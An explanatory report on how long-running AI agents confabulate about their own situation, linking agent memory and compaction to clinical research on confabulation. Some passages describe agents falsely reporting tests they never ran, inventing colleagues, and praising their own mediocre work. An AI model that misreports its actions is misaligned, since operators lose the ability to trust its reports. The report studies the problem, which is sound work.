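# Confabulation by long-running AI agents about their own situation

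## What a long-running agent knows about itself, and what counts as confabulation

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. It keeps going until it has finished its task, which may take hours or weeks. As it works, it makes many statements about what it is, where it is working, whom it has dealt with and what it has done. Sometimes it reports a colleague who does not exist or a test it never ran, shows no sign of trying to deceive anyone, and continues as though the report were true. Claudius, the Claude model that Anthropic put in charge of a small office shop in 2025, described a conversation with an employee who did not exist. Clinicians have long called the human version of this confabulation, and many writers now use the term for language models too.

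How an agent can go wrong about itself depends on what it has to go on, and that is almost entirely text.

### The agent loop

The language model in an agent only takes in text and produces more text. The software around it, called the harness, passes it messages, runs its tools and stores its history. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness combines the user's request with a set of instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle, which may repeat hundreds of times, ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool request.

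Each of these Codex requests includes the conversation so far, because the model retains nothing from the last call. Training fixed the model's parameters beforehand, and the job does not change them. They contain a great deal of information about how offices and software projects generally run, but nothing about what happened in this office yesterday. To report correctly on its own last hour, the agent must use the text that the harness has just given it or look the matter up with a tool.

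The harness gives each message a role. In OpenAI's interface the roles are system, developer, user and assistant, from highest to lowest priority. "Assistant" marks the model's own messages. Tool results come back as a separate kind of item, which some other systems give its own role, "tool". A role sets how much weight a piece of text should have, but it is a less reliable guide to who wrote the text. For example, when a Codex session starts, the harness inserts a message stating the agent's working folder, and this message has the role of user although no user typed it. If the folder changes during the session, the harness adds a second message of the same form and leaves the first in place.

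Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. Codex receives the reasoning as a summary plus an encrypted block, and sends the block back with the next request. This lets the model use its earlier reasoning, but the person running the agent can read only the summary.

### What happens when the window fills

The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Long jobs exceed it. In *Context engineering*, a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, Isabella He (2026) sets up a demonstration agent that must read eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each, or about 329,000 tokens in total, before it writes anything. Recall also gets worse as the window fills, well before it reaches the limit.

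Developers have several ways around this, and each affects what the agent can later tell about itself. Compaction replaces the long history with a shorter summary so that the agent can keep working. It covers everything in the history, including the user's messages, the model's own messages, tool calls, their results, and even earlier summaries. Isabella He calls it "lossy by design". Something a user stated and something the model guessed can end up in the same paragraph, without the role labels that used to separate them. In an early version of Codex, the model wrote the summary as a message, which then served as the new starting point. The current version includes an encrypted item that the operator cannot read.

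Tool-result clearing is less drastic. The harness deletes old results but keeps the record of the calls. An agent that ran tests on Tuesday can still see that it ran them, but a placeholder has replaced the outcome. It can run the tests again or guess what the outcome was.

An agent can also save notes and read them again later. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude models a folder for these notes and a built-in instruction to check it before doing anything else, to record status, progress and thoughts, and to assume that the context window "might be reset at any moment". When the model opens a note, it receives the text as a tool result, just as it receives the output of a test.

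Some developers go further and start a new agent with an empty context window and a handoff file from its predecessor. Anthropic wrote, in a post quoted by VentureBeat, that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". For long projects, it therefore recommends a standing instruction to read the change log first, so that the agent does not retry failed approaches.

Put together, the text from which an agent must work out its own situation looks roughly like this:

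| Text | Who wrote it | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | developer or operator | system or developer message |
| Working folder, permissions | harness | user or developer message |
| Requests | user | user message |
| Earlier replies and tool calls | model | assistant messages, call records |
| Earlier reasoning | model | reasoning items |
| Test output, web pages, emails | programs, people, other agents | tool results |
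| Notes | mostly the model | tool results |
| Summary after compaction | usually the model | replaces the earlier history |

Half the rows are largely the model's own writing. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, put the arrangement in symbols. At step t the agent picks its action as

aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ, Q),

where π is the agent's policy, Q the task, oₜ what it observes and mₜ what it retrieves from memory. The observation depends on the true state of the environment and on the part of the history visible to the agent. The past has no other way in. And the memory store grows out of a selection from tool outputs, feedback, reasoning traces, partial plans and self-evaluations, of which the last three are the agent's own products.

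A fuller record than the agent's context window often exists outside the model. This record, called the trajectory, is the full log of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the word "session" for a log of this kind, to which the harness only adds, and warns that "The session is not Claude's context window". In that system the harness can retrieve parts of the log. When it doesn't, a person with the log can check claims that the agent can't check from its context window alone.

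### Four kinds of claim

An agent makes a claim about its own situation when it states what it is, where it is working, what it can do, whom it deals with, or what it and others have said and done. These claims fall into four kinds. Each example is an invented case in which the agent's claim is false.

- Identity and body: "I'm at my desk on the third floor until five."
- Environment and abilities: "I have no way to search the web from here", from an agent with a working search tool.
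- Contacts: "Priya in finance is handling the invoice", when no Priya has ever written and the firm employs none.
- History: "I ran the full test suite last night and everything passed."

The kinds overlap. "Priya approved the budget on Monday" is about both a contact and the agent's history, and it can be wrong about either. Denials count too. An agent that writes "nobody asked me to stop" when somebody did has made a false claim about its history.

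The context window contains more about some of the four than others. The harness usually puts the working folder and the list of tools there, so an agent that gets these wrong has contradicted text in front of it. The last compaction may have removed the lines about contacts and history, and the agent will readily substitute something plausible from its general knowledge of how offices work.

### What counts as confabulation

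As a working definition, an agent confabulates when it makes a false statement or record without evident intent to deceive and treats it as true. Records include private notes as well as messages to people. An agent treats a claim as true when it repeats it, saves it, plans around it, or stands by it when asked. In this report, "confabulates", "knows" and "believes" describe an agent's behaviour and imply nothing about its experience.

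An agent that gives the wrong year for a treaty has made an error about the outside world. Many writers would call that confabulation too, and the cause may be similar to that of a false claim about the agent's own situation, but anyone can check the year in a reference book. Checking a claim about the agent's own situation requires the trajectory. Some sentences make both kinds of claim. "I ran the tests and they pass" is partly about the code and partly about the agent, and the code may be sound even if the agent never ran a test.

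A false report is a lie only if the agent intends to deceive. If an agent's reasoning shows that it knew it had skipped the tests, and it then reports that it ran them, the report looks like a lie. If the reasoning shows no such knowledge, the same report counts as confabulation because there is no evidence of intent. That classification could change, since the operator may see only a summary of the reasoning.

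An agent also isn't confabulating when it correctly reports a wrong tool result. If a calendar service returns a meeting that was cancelled last week and the agent passes it on, the statement is false, but the error came from the calendar. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, similarly describe a model that repeats an error from its training data as misinformed rather than confabulating. This exclusion is harder to apply to an agent's own notes. If an agent writes down a meeting it never had, then opens the note the next day and reports the meeting, it is faithfully reporting a tool result. But the agent wrote that result itself, so it still confabulated, on the day it wrote the note.

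An agent's opinions of its own work are harder to classify as confabulation. An Anthropic engineering post on harness design reports that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a human observer finds it plainly mediocre. An agent that calls a dull web page elegant has shown poor judgement, but it has not made a false record of its actions, as it would by writing that it had tried every button on the page when it had tried none.

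Other authors define confabulation differently. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency, applies the word to any false content that a generative system states confidently in response to prompts, including output that contradicts the system's earlier statements. This definition is much wider, since it covers every factual slip. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses a narrower one, in which a confabulation must be both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. That test suits single answers, but it would miss many of an agent's false claims about itself, because once an invented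 meeting is in the notes, the agent may well report it the same way every time.

### Why not "hallucination"

The more common word for all this is "hallucination", but several medical writers dislike it. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that a hallucination is a sensory experience without a stimulus, and that language models have no sensory experiences. They think "confabulation" does not imply consciousness, though they grant that fewer people understand it. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, likewise objects that "hallucination" wrongly describes the error as one of perception. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, add that "confabulation" is more considerate of people with mental illness, and that healthy people also confabulate when they reconstruct everyday memories. They acknowledge that both words are anthropomorphic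 and borrowed from psychiatry.

Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* that chatbots neither hallucinate nor confabulate, even metaphorically, because the human mind is the wrong place to look for an understanding of their mistakes. This is a good objection to using "confabulation" as an explanation. Even de Boer and colleagues, who favour the word, hold that the likeness lies in observable behaviour and that the mechanisms are fundamentally different. The word can still be used as a label for a kind of behaviour, though the comparison with patients also has limits.

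Agents give us a further reason to distinguish "confabulation" from "hallucination." De Boer and colleagues find "hallucination" more fitting for speech recognition programs, which take in sound and sometimes transcribe words that nobody spoke. An agent that misreads a screenshot as containing a button that isn't there would be a similar case, but an agent that invents a meeting last Tuesday has not misread any input.

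### Why it matters more in an agent

A chatbot's false remark about itself does harm mostly when a reader believes it, but an agent can cause harm directly by acting on its own false remark. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey that uses the term "hallucination" rather than "confabulation", lists three ways agents' errors differ from ordinary model errors: agents make more kinds of error, the errors spread through more steps, and the consequences are more serious because the agent acts.

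An agent's beliefs about its situation affect its behavior, and can make its work worse even when no one is deceived. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work early as it neared what it believed was the limit of its context window. The tendency was strong enough that compaction alone did not fix it. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this.

Storage makes an error last. Lin and colleagues describe the agent as acting on a belief state bₜ, its working picture of an environment it cannot see directly, and updating that picture as

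bₜ₊₁ = L(bₜ, mₜ₊₁, aₜ, rₜ, oₜ₊₁),

that is, from the old picture together with memory, the latest action, the reward for it and the new observation. The old picture is among the inputs. A false item in it can therefore pass into the next one, and the one after, until some observation contradicts it. Failed tests contradict a false claim about code soon enough. Ordinary work seldom turns up evidence that a colleague does not exist.

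Agents also pass their claims on to other agents and to later sessions. In Anthropic's harness for building applications, one agent plans, another writes the code and a third tests it, and they communicate by writing files for one another to read. The engineer who built it kept the planner away from detailed technical decisions, fearing that a mistake there would carry through to all the later work. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that goes through agents' past sessions and memory stores, looks for patterns and revises what the agents will remember. The operator can review the changes first or let the process make them automatically. If the changes are automatic, a colleague whom an agent invented in one session could enter the memory that later sessions start from before anyone has reviewed it.

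## Provoked and spontaneous confabulation in patients

An agent may invent a colleague when someone asks who approved a budget, or it may mention her unprompted and then email her. Psychiatrists and neurologists have seen the same difference in patients for more than a century. They call a confabulation provoked when it answers a question or other demand for information, and spontaneous when the patient offers it unprompted. Over time, however, researchers have defined these terms differently, and "spontaneous" is now used to describe how a false memory arises, how strange it is and whether the patient acts on it.

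### From Korsakoff to Kopelman

In the late 1880s the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described patients, many of them heavy drinkers, who could no longer form lasting memories and who gave detailed accounts of events that had never happened. They could otherwise seem well. Kopelman's 2002 review, *Disorders of memory*, quotes Korsakoff's observation that they reasoned soundly, played chess and could "make witty remarks". One woman, talking about past holidays, mixed up real memories of her journeys to Finland and the Crimea.

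In 1901 the German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer divided confabulations into two groups. Momentary confabulations were remarks made on the spot to cover a memory gap and avoid embarrassment, so he also called them confabulations of embarrassment. Fantastic confabulations were elaborate stories that went far beyond what was needed to fill one. According to Schnider (2003), Bonhoeffer thought that patients needed some mental agility to confabulate out of embarrassment.

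Berlyne kept both groups in 1972 but described momentary confabulation more closely, as a true memory from the patient's recent past that is displaced in time and always provoked by a question. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* (Caetano, Pinho and colleagues, 2023) reports that Kopelman replaced "momentary" with "provoked" and "fantastic" with "spontaneous" in 1987. "Fantastic" describes the content of a story, while "spontaneous" describes how it arises, and a patient can volunteer a dull story or invent a wild one under questioning.

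Kopelman (1987) asked patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, patients with Alzheimer's disease and healthy people to retell a short story, and looked at what they added. Healthy people who retold it after a week made errors much like those the patients made after a far shorter delay. He concluded that provoked confabulation is a normal response to a weak memory. Spontaneous confabulation seemed to him to require more than amnesia, probably damage to the frontal lobes as well.

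His 2002 review keeps to this view. Remembering always involves some reconstruction, and the weaker the stored trace, the more errors the memory contains. In spontaneous confabulation, by contrast, the patient persistently pours out false memories, often believing them with conviction. One of his patients believed that her parents often visited her in hospital, though one had died four years earlier and the other twenty years earlier. She also said that her brother was on the 24th floor of a 12-storey building.

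### Schnider's four forms

It is hard to show that a patient's remark was unprompted, because something the examiner said or did, or even the act of supervising the patient, may have set it off. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, therefore used a criterion suggested by Berlyne and counted patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they ever acted on their false ideas. A man who said he was going to address parliament counted only if he acted on the idea, for example by packing his suitcase.

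Armin Schnider, a Swiss neurologist, later expanded the two forms, provoked and spontaneous, into four. Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues looked for all four in 29 patients with severe amnesia after a first brain injury (*Forms of confabulation*, 2012).

| Form | What elicits it | Typical content | Does the patient act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions, or simple provoked confabulations | a request to recall a word list or story | words or details that were not in the material | no |
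| Momentary | usually a question or a conversation, occasionally no obvious prompt | a plausible but false account of recent doings or plans | no; a patient who does so belongs in the next row |
| Behaviorally spontaneous | often nothing; the ideas also come out in conversation | plausible duties and plans that do not fit the patient's present situation | yes, at least now and then |
| Fantastic | mostly questions, sometimes nothing | illogical or impossible events | not clearly |

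Behaviorally spontaneous confabulation is both a kind of statement and a syndrome. Patients with the syndrome have amnesia and are disoriented, mistaking the date, the place or the reason they are there. Only one of the 29 patients produced fantastic confabulations, a 34-year-old man whose brain had gone short of oxygen during a cardiac arrest. For weeks he told the staff about his spy missions and about a helicopter full of armed soldiers that had landed in his garden. He mostly stayed in bed but occasionally tried to leave the unit. He never explained why, so nobody could tell whether he was acting on his stories.

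### What the patients believed

Patients who act on their confabulations usually have much more ordinary ideas. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes a retired psychiatrist hospitalized after an artery at the front of her brain ruptured. She was convinced that she worked at the clinic, and she repeatedly walked out of her own therapy sessions to see patients. A young lawyer with limbic encephalitis, an inflammation of brain regions that support memory and emotion, searched desperately for her files, believing that the court was expecting her. Both women kept their beliefs even after failing to find the patients or the files. Schnider attributes these confabulations to a failure of reality filtering, his term for sensing whether an activated memory refers to the present.

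Both women's false ideas came from their own working lives. Schnider finds that such ideas mostly come from real experiences, especially habits. The ten patients in the 2012 series who acted on their confabulations fit this fairly well. Five of them repeatedly tried to leave the unit to go to work, and another kept preparing to receive dinner guests. But one man's confabulation did not reflect a habit. He thought he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who were both alive and visited him regularly.

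Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, give habits an even larger role. In their account, a patient typically reports something that happened many times as a single event that happened yesterday. They call this "habits confabulation" and consider it by far the most frequent kind, whether or not a question prompted it. Bizarre or implausible stories made up less than 5% of the confabulations in the studies they review.

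A listener who does not know the patient's life may therefore notice nothing wrong. Dalla Barba and La Corte describe a patient, MG, who was waiting for a brain scan. He told the radiologist that he had come to hospital that day with a friend who needed admission to the neurology department, and that a neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and sent him for the scan. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing. Another patient, who was 67, explained that her illness had begun with a sore throat, so she couldn't go to school and her mother called the doctor. Her answer would seem sensible to someone who didn't know her age.

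Not every case fits the habit account. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* (Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2020) describes a 77-year-old woman, A.R., who confabulated in answer to five questions in a long interview. Only two of the five answers could be classed as habits. At home she had told stories about journeys she had never made, and when doctors asked why there were no photographs, she confabulated plausible reasons. A spontaneous confabulation can therefore lead to a series of provoked ones when somebody checks it.

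These patients often hold on to their false beliefs when faced with evidence against them. Schnider reports that one man in a hospital in Berne conceded that the view from the window did not look like Bordeaux, then added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!" The trial report *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* also describes patients who feel strongly that they are right.

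### Do patients confabulate to fill gaps?

Bonhoeffer's explanation has lasted. The 1994 edition of the American psychiatric manual defined confabulation as the recitation of imaginary events "to fill gaps in memory", and the archived entry on the subject in StatPearls, a medical reference work, still gives this as the hypothesis. It sounds plausible that a person who is asked about yesterday and cannot remember it would say something to fill the gap.

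If patients confabulate because they have a gap in memory, then questions they cannot know the answer to should make them confabulate. Schnider and colleagues wrote 15 questions about people, places and things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?", and mixed them with 15 real ones. Healthy people gave an average of 0.8 answers to the invented questions. Amnesic patients who did not act on confabulations gave 1.1, and spontaneous confabulators gave 3.2. The differences were not statistically significant.

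That result is weak by itself, because only five spontaneous confabulators took the test and their average was four times that of the healthy group. The individual patients are more informative. Two of the five answered none of the invented questions, even though one of them had many false memories. He was a 45-year-old man who had injured his brain in a motorcycle accident. He produced 26 false words when he tried to recall word lists, and he once went into a doctor's office to ask for the telephone so that he could arrange that afternoon's deer hunt. Some confabulating patients also did as well as healthy people at recognising pictures and nonsense words they had seen a little earlier, so their stored memories did not necessarily have large gaps.

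The neurologist Gianfranco Dalla Barba put a similar check into his interview for confabulating patients. The current version has 165 questions, 15 on each of eleven subjects, including the patient's past, present surroundings and plans. In two of the eleven sets, the proper answer to every question is "I don't know". Some of these questions are about general knowledge and others about the patient's own life, such as what they did on 13 March 1985. Almost nobody, with or without amnesia, can say what they did on a date like that.

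Patients mostly respond to the "I don't know" questions by saying that they don't know. Nahum and colleagues gave an earlier version of the interview to 19 of their patients, and all of them confabulated at least once, which healthy people normally never do. But they confabulated so rarely on the "I don't know" questions that the researchers did not analyse those answers separately. A.R., the woman with the imaginary journeys, answered all 30 correctly.

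Some patients, however, do answer questions that nobody could answer. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a man who confabulated unusually often when asked such "I don't know" questions about his own life, as an earlier patient of the same team had done.

A gap in memory alone, however, does not make most patients confabulate. They confabulate about yesterday or this afternoon, when they can draw on a lifetime of similar days, but admit that they don't know what happened on an arbitrary date. This is evidence against gap-filling as a general account of confabulation. It is weaker evidence against embarrassment as a motive, because a patient has no reason to be embarrassed about forgetting 13 March 1985, but might be embarrassed that he cannot say whether his wife visited this morning.

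Schnider's group has since conceded part of the point. In the 2012 series, 5 of the 25 patients tested with invented names and words made up at least one answer. Patients who made up more answers tended to confabulate more in Dalla Barba's interview (a correlation of 0.69). Nahum and colleagues conclude that some momentary confabulations reflect a tendency, "conscious or not", to fill gaps.

The correlation does not explain why patients fill gaps in memory. They may be embarrassed, or they may want their illness to seem less severe than it is. The psychiatrist Arnold Pick suggested in 1921 that memory might fill its gaps automatically, as vision fills in the eye's blind spot. Kopelman's account of weak memories does not require a motive either, since a patient can reconstruct an event badly without trying to cover anything up. Slowness at switching between tasks also predicted momentary confabulations,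 so several different faults may produce them.

### How far the forms come apart

Spontaneous confabulation does not appear to be simply a more severe form of provoked confabulation. Schnider and colleagues studied 16 amnesic patients, six of whom had the spontaneous form and acted on their confabulations. They measured provoked confabulation by counting the false words that patients produced when recalling word lists, where healthy people average about one. The six patients did not differ from the other ten on this measure, though they should have produced more false words if the spontaneous form were just a worse case of the provoked one.

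Each kind of confabulation occurred without the other in individual patients, which neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. A 58-year-old woman produced no false words and was usually astonished to hear that she had learned a list. Yet she would pack her suitcase in the morning and say goodbye to a nurse because she had to feed her little boy, although her children were grown up. A 42-year-old woman produced 37 false words, many of them from tests she had taken on other occasions, but she never confabulated in conversation.

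A third patient in the series, a 53-year-old woman, invented unrealistic activities when the staff asked about her plans for the day, and made up a story to explain why the hospital had to be in a different city. She did this only in reply to questions and never tried to carry out any of the plans. Most people would call these answers provoked confabulations, but her score counted only false words from the lists. The 1996 result therefore separates mistakes in list recall from false beliefs that patients act on, but it is much less informative about false answers to ordinary questions.

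Nahum and colleagues filled this gap by measuring both. Intrusions in list recall again had no clear relation to any of the other forms. But patients who acted on their confabulations gave more false answers to questions, an average of 10 compared with 5 for the others, though the difference was no longer significant once the researchers left out questions about the date and the surroundings. Individual patients did not always fit this pattern. One who acted on his false ideas gave only one false answer, while another gave seven and acted on none. The researchers treat behaviorally spontaneous confabulation as a special case of momentary confabulation that has its own cause, and they think the term "provoked confabulation" is of little use unless one specifies the type.

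The clearest case of spontaneous confabulation without provoked confabulation is A.G., the second patient of Belli and colleagues, who had early Alzheimer's disease. His relatives and friends reported that he confabulated freely. For example, he was certain that his sister, who looked after his house, was stealing from it. She had probably moved things. Yet he confabulated on none of the 165 questions in Dalla Barba's interview. The researchers gave him the interview only once, more than two years after his first visit, and he might have done worse earlier. Still, an examiner who relied on that interview alone would have missed his confabulations.

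### What remains in dispute

Several researchers have held that the forms differ only in severity. The double dissociations make this hard to defend for list intrusions, but the distinction between momentary and behaviorally spontaneous confabulation is less certain, because most patients with behaviorally spontaneous confabulation also have momentary confabulations. Dalla Barba and La Corte object to the distinction between provoked and spontaneous confabulation because they find that it fails to classify many confabulations and that the content is much the same in both types.

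Authors disagree about what spontaneous confabulation looks like. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, a philosophical paper, groups behaviorally spontaneous confabulations with fantastic ones as patently false and bizarre, but the confabulations of the psychiatrist looking for her patients and the lawyer looking for her files do not fit that description. It also argues that a confabulation may happen to be true, which would rule out defining confabulation as false memory. El Haj, Colombel and colleagues (2020), in *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease*, find no consensus on causes, classification or definition.

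An examiner can count provoked confabulations in an hour with a list of questions, and most studies have done so. Spontaneous ones are harder to find because someone has to be there when they happen and know enough about the patient's life to recognise them. That person is usually a relative or a nurse. It is also not obvious whether A.R.'s travel stories were provoked or spontaneous. She tended to tell them when she saw pictures of foreign cities. Nobody had asked her anything, but the pictures had evidently prompted the stories.

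## How people tell where a memory came from, and how that fails

"Provoked" and "spontaneous" describe the circumstances in which a patient confabulates, but they don't explain why the patient mistakes a false memory for a true one. Most explanations start from source monitoring, the ability to judge where a piece of information came from. Healthy people use it all day, for example when they wonder whether they took a pill or only thought about taking it. Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that separates what people perceived from what they imagined or produced themselves.

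### How people infer a source

Johnson and Raye introduced reality monitoring in 1981, and Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay built it into a broader framework in 1993. They assume that a memory carries no label stating its source, so people have to infer it. *Source Monitoring*, an encyclopedia entry by Johnson and Mitchell, describes how people do this.

During an event, a person stores some of its features, such as the place, people, colours, emotions and the person's thoughts. When some of these features later come back to mind, the person judges where the memory came from by comparing them with what memories from various sources are usually like. Memories of perceived events tend to have more detail about sensations, time and place. Memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of mental effort, such as deliberately picturing something. A memory with a lot of visual detail therefore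 seems like something the person saw. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and who may conclude that it was on the radio. People may weigh the features together or match the whole memory against earlier ones of known origin.

People usually judge where a memory came from quickly and without deliberation. When a mistake would have serious consequences, they tend to check more slowly, by recalling more information and reasoning about it. For example, someone may vividly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recall that Frank was out of town that week.

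Both the quick judgement and the slow check can go wrong, because memories from different sources overlap. Some dreams, for example, are more vivid than some waking events. Errors increase when the sources resemble each other, when attention was divided during the event, and when the person has little time to decide or applies low standards. Expectations can also cause errors. In a 1981 experiment by Brewer and Treyens, people waited briefly in an office and were later asked what had been in it. They tended to remember books, though there were none, and to forget a skull that was in the room. In this framework, the same process produces both accurate and inaccurate memories.

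Text carries particularly few clues to its source. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), 184 people thought up solutions to problems and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say where each idea and sentence had come from. The odds of attributing an idea correctly were 95% lower when the chatbot had helped with the idea and the person had written the sentence alone than when the person had done both alone. The participants also overestimated how well they had done. They were healthy, and their only difficulty was that the chatbot's words looked much like their own.

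### Strategic retrieval and temporal consciousness

If source monitoring fails badly enough, a patient might mistake a daydream or an old memory for something that happened this morning. Johnson and Mitchell attribute confabulation to such failures after damage to the frontal lobes. Three other accounts each attribute it to a different fault.

Morris Moscovitch, Asaf Gilboa and their colleagues attribute confabulation to a failure of strategic retrieval, the deliberate effort of searching memory and checking what comes up. When brain damage impairs it, a question or passing thought still brings up associated memories automatically, and the patient accepts the first one. A patient asked about yesterday might think of the office and report a day at work.

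Some evidence from word lists complicates the strategic retrieval account. Schnider and colleagues found that amnesic patients who produced more false words when recalling a list also remembered more of the real words after a delay (a correlation of 0.76). These patients also did better on a fluency test, which asks for words that begin with a given letter or meet a similar rule (0.51). The researchers suggest that these patients searched a poor memory broadly, which produced more correct words but also more false ones. A defender of strategic retrieval can answer that the patients searched well but checked badly, though poor checking would then have to explain most of the errors.

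Gianfranco Dalla Barba thinks theories of this type assume an unconscious inspector in the frontal lobes who already knows which memories are true. His own account rests on temporal consciousness, the ability to experience something as part of one's personal past, present or future. He contrasts it with knowing consciousness, which covers impersonal facts, such as who is president. Dalla Barba and La Corte argue that in confabulating patients, temporal consciousness still works but can no longer reach memories of single events. It draws instead on well-established knowledge of routines, which would explain why so many patients report a habit as a single event.

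Serra and colleagues ran a recognition test in which people studied some items once and others four times. Confabulating patients mistook the repeated items for ones they had seen only once, but non-confabulating amnesic patients did not. *Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation* (La Corte, George and colleagues, 2011) describes a patient, TA, who confabulated about their own past, present surroundings and future but not about impersonal knowledge.

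The account is harder to apply to MG, the man who told a radiologist about a friend who did not exist. Nothing suggests that MG was in the habit of taking friends to hospital. Dalla Barba and La Corte propose that when no habit fits, the patient's brain supplies the most plausible explanation of the present situation. That may be right, but with this addition the theory can accommodate almost any plausible story. Its anatomical claim is easier to test. Dalla Barba and La Corte hold that confabulation requires at least part of the hippocampus, a structure needed for forming new memories, and that a patient who confabulated after losing it on both sides would be evidence against their theory. Schnider replies that severe hippocampal damage does not prevent confabulation. They also disagree about a published case of limbic encephalitis, in which Dalla Barba and La Corte note that the inflammation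 was only mild on the right side.

### Reality filtering and the two-run task

Schnider began by asking why patients act on memories that have nothing to do with the present. In his account, a healthy brain checks each memory as it becomes active, about 200 to 300 milliseconds after something evokes it. If the memory does not refer to the present, the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eye sockets, signals this before the person has recognised what the memory is about. Without the signal, every memory seems to concern the present, and the person may act on it.

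Schnider and colleagues devised a test of this ability for their 1996 study. The patient sees a run of 120 pictures, each for two seconds, and says for each one whether it has already appeared in this run. Eight of the pictures appear six times each and the other 72 appear once, so 40 showings are repeats and the correct answer for the other 80 is "no". A patient can do this by familiarity alone, since any picture that looks familiar must be a repeat.

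An hour later the patient does the task again with the same pictures. This time a different eight are repeated, and the eight from the first run appear among those shown only once. The examiner tells the patient to forget the first run and report only repeats within the new one. Every picture is already familiar, so familiarity no longer identifies the repeats. The patient has to sense whether a picture has already appeared in this run or only in the earlier one.

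The score, which the group later called temporal context confusion, is

TCC = FP₂ / H₂ − FP₁ / H₁,

where H is the number of hits, meaning repeats that the patient correctly reports, and FP is the number of false positives, meaning first showings that the patient wrongly calls repeats. The subscripts give the run.

In an invented example, one patient has 30 hits and 6 false positives in the first run, a ratio of false positives to hits of 0.20. In the second run she has 30 hits and 21 false positives, a ratio of 0.70. Her score is the difference, 0.50. A second patient has 24 hits and 6 false positives in the first run (0.25), then 20 hits and 6 false positives in the second (0.30), so his score is 0.05. Her score is higher because she confuses the runs, even though his memory is worse. Someone who said "yes" to everything would have 40 hits and 80 false positives in both runs and would score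 zero.

In the 1996 study, five patients who acted on their confabulations took the test. Each scored higher than every other amnesic patient and every healthy participant, while the other amnesic patients scored about the same as the healthy group. The number of false words in list recall was unrelated to the score, so the test detected one form of confabulation but not the other. The sample was small, but Nahum and colleagues later found the same strong link between acting on confabulations and high scores in a larger series, using two tasks of this kind. Momentary confabulations were also associated with one of their measures.

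Healthy people find the second run easy. In *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Liverani, Manuel and colleagues, 2016), 19 healthy people did a version with photographs and correctly rejected 96 to 97% of the first showings in that run. Half the photographs were pleasant and half neutral, and the brain response that Schnider associates with filtering was the same for both. This is some evidence against the idea that patients confuse reality because they prefer a happier version of it, although none of the participants was a patient.

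### Disorientation and recovery

Patients whose false positives increased more in the second run were also more disoriented, getting more questions wrong about the date, the place and their own situation. The severity of a patient's amnesia was only weakly related to disorientation.

Schnider also reports that when individual patients regained the ability to tell the runs apart, they stopped confabulating and acting inappropriately, and again knew where they were. This is better evidence than a single comparison between groups, because each patient is compared with their own earlier state. It does not prove that one change caused the other, since a healing brain may recover several abilities at once.

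Schnider connects the filter with extinction, an animal's ability to stop expecting a reward that no longer arrives. His group asked amnesic patients to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Patients who confused reality learned the rule as well as other amnesic patients, but had more trouble switching to the other face once the target had moved. Patients who had more trouble switching were also more disoriented. The same failure may explain why the psychiatrist kept leaving her therapy sessions to look for patients who were never there.

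Schnider himself describes limits to the task. A patient who remembers nothing of the first run has nothing to confuse with the second. Strategy also affects the result. One suspicious patient refused to call anything a repeat in the second run, which would make the formula divide by zero. He showed the usual pattern only after the examiners told him that correct "yes" answers also counted. The task may not predict confabulation very well in groups of patients who share a diagnosis but differ in how severe their amnesia is.

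Dalla Barba and La Corte add two objections. They doubt that anyone could verify a memory such as "Last night I had dinner at the restaurant" in a fifth of a second. They also point out that the experiments cover minutes, while patients confuse the present with events from decades ago. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because Schnider claims only that the brain detects a memory's relation to the present that quickly, before the person examines its content. The second is harder to answer, because even the 1996 study covered only an hour, far less than the decades since a patient's children were small.

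### Two questions or one?

Schnider argues that his task differs from a source-memory test, although it resembles one because the patient has to decide whether a familiar picture comes from the first run or the second. In ordinary source-memory tests, people work out, consciously and with effort, which past episode a memory belongs to. In his task, they judge whether a memory belongs to the present, which healthy people do with almost no effort. The two kinds of task also activate different parts of the frontal lobes. His main argument is that performance on source-memory tests does not predict who will have behaviorally spontaneous confabulation.

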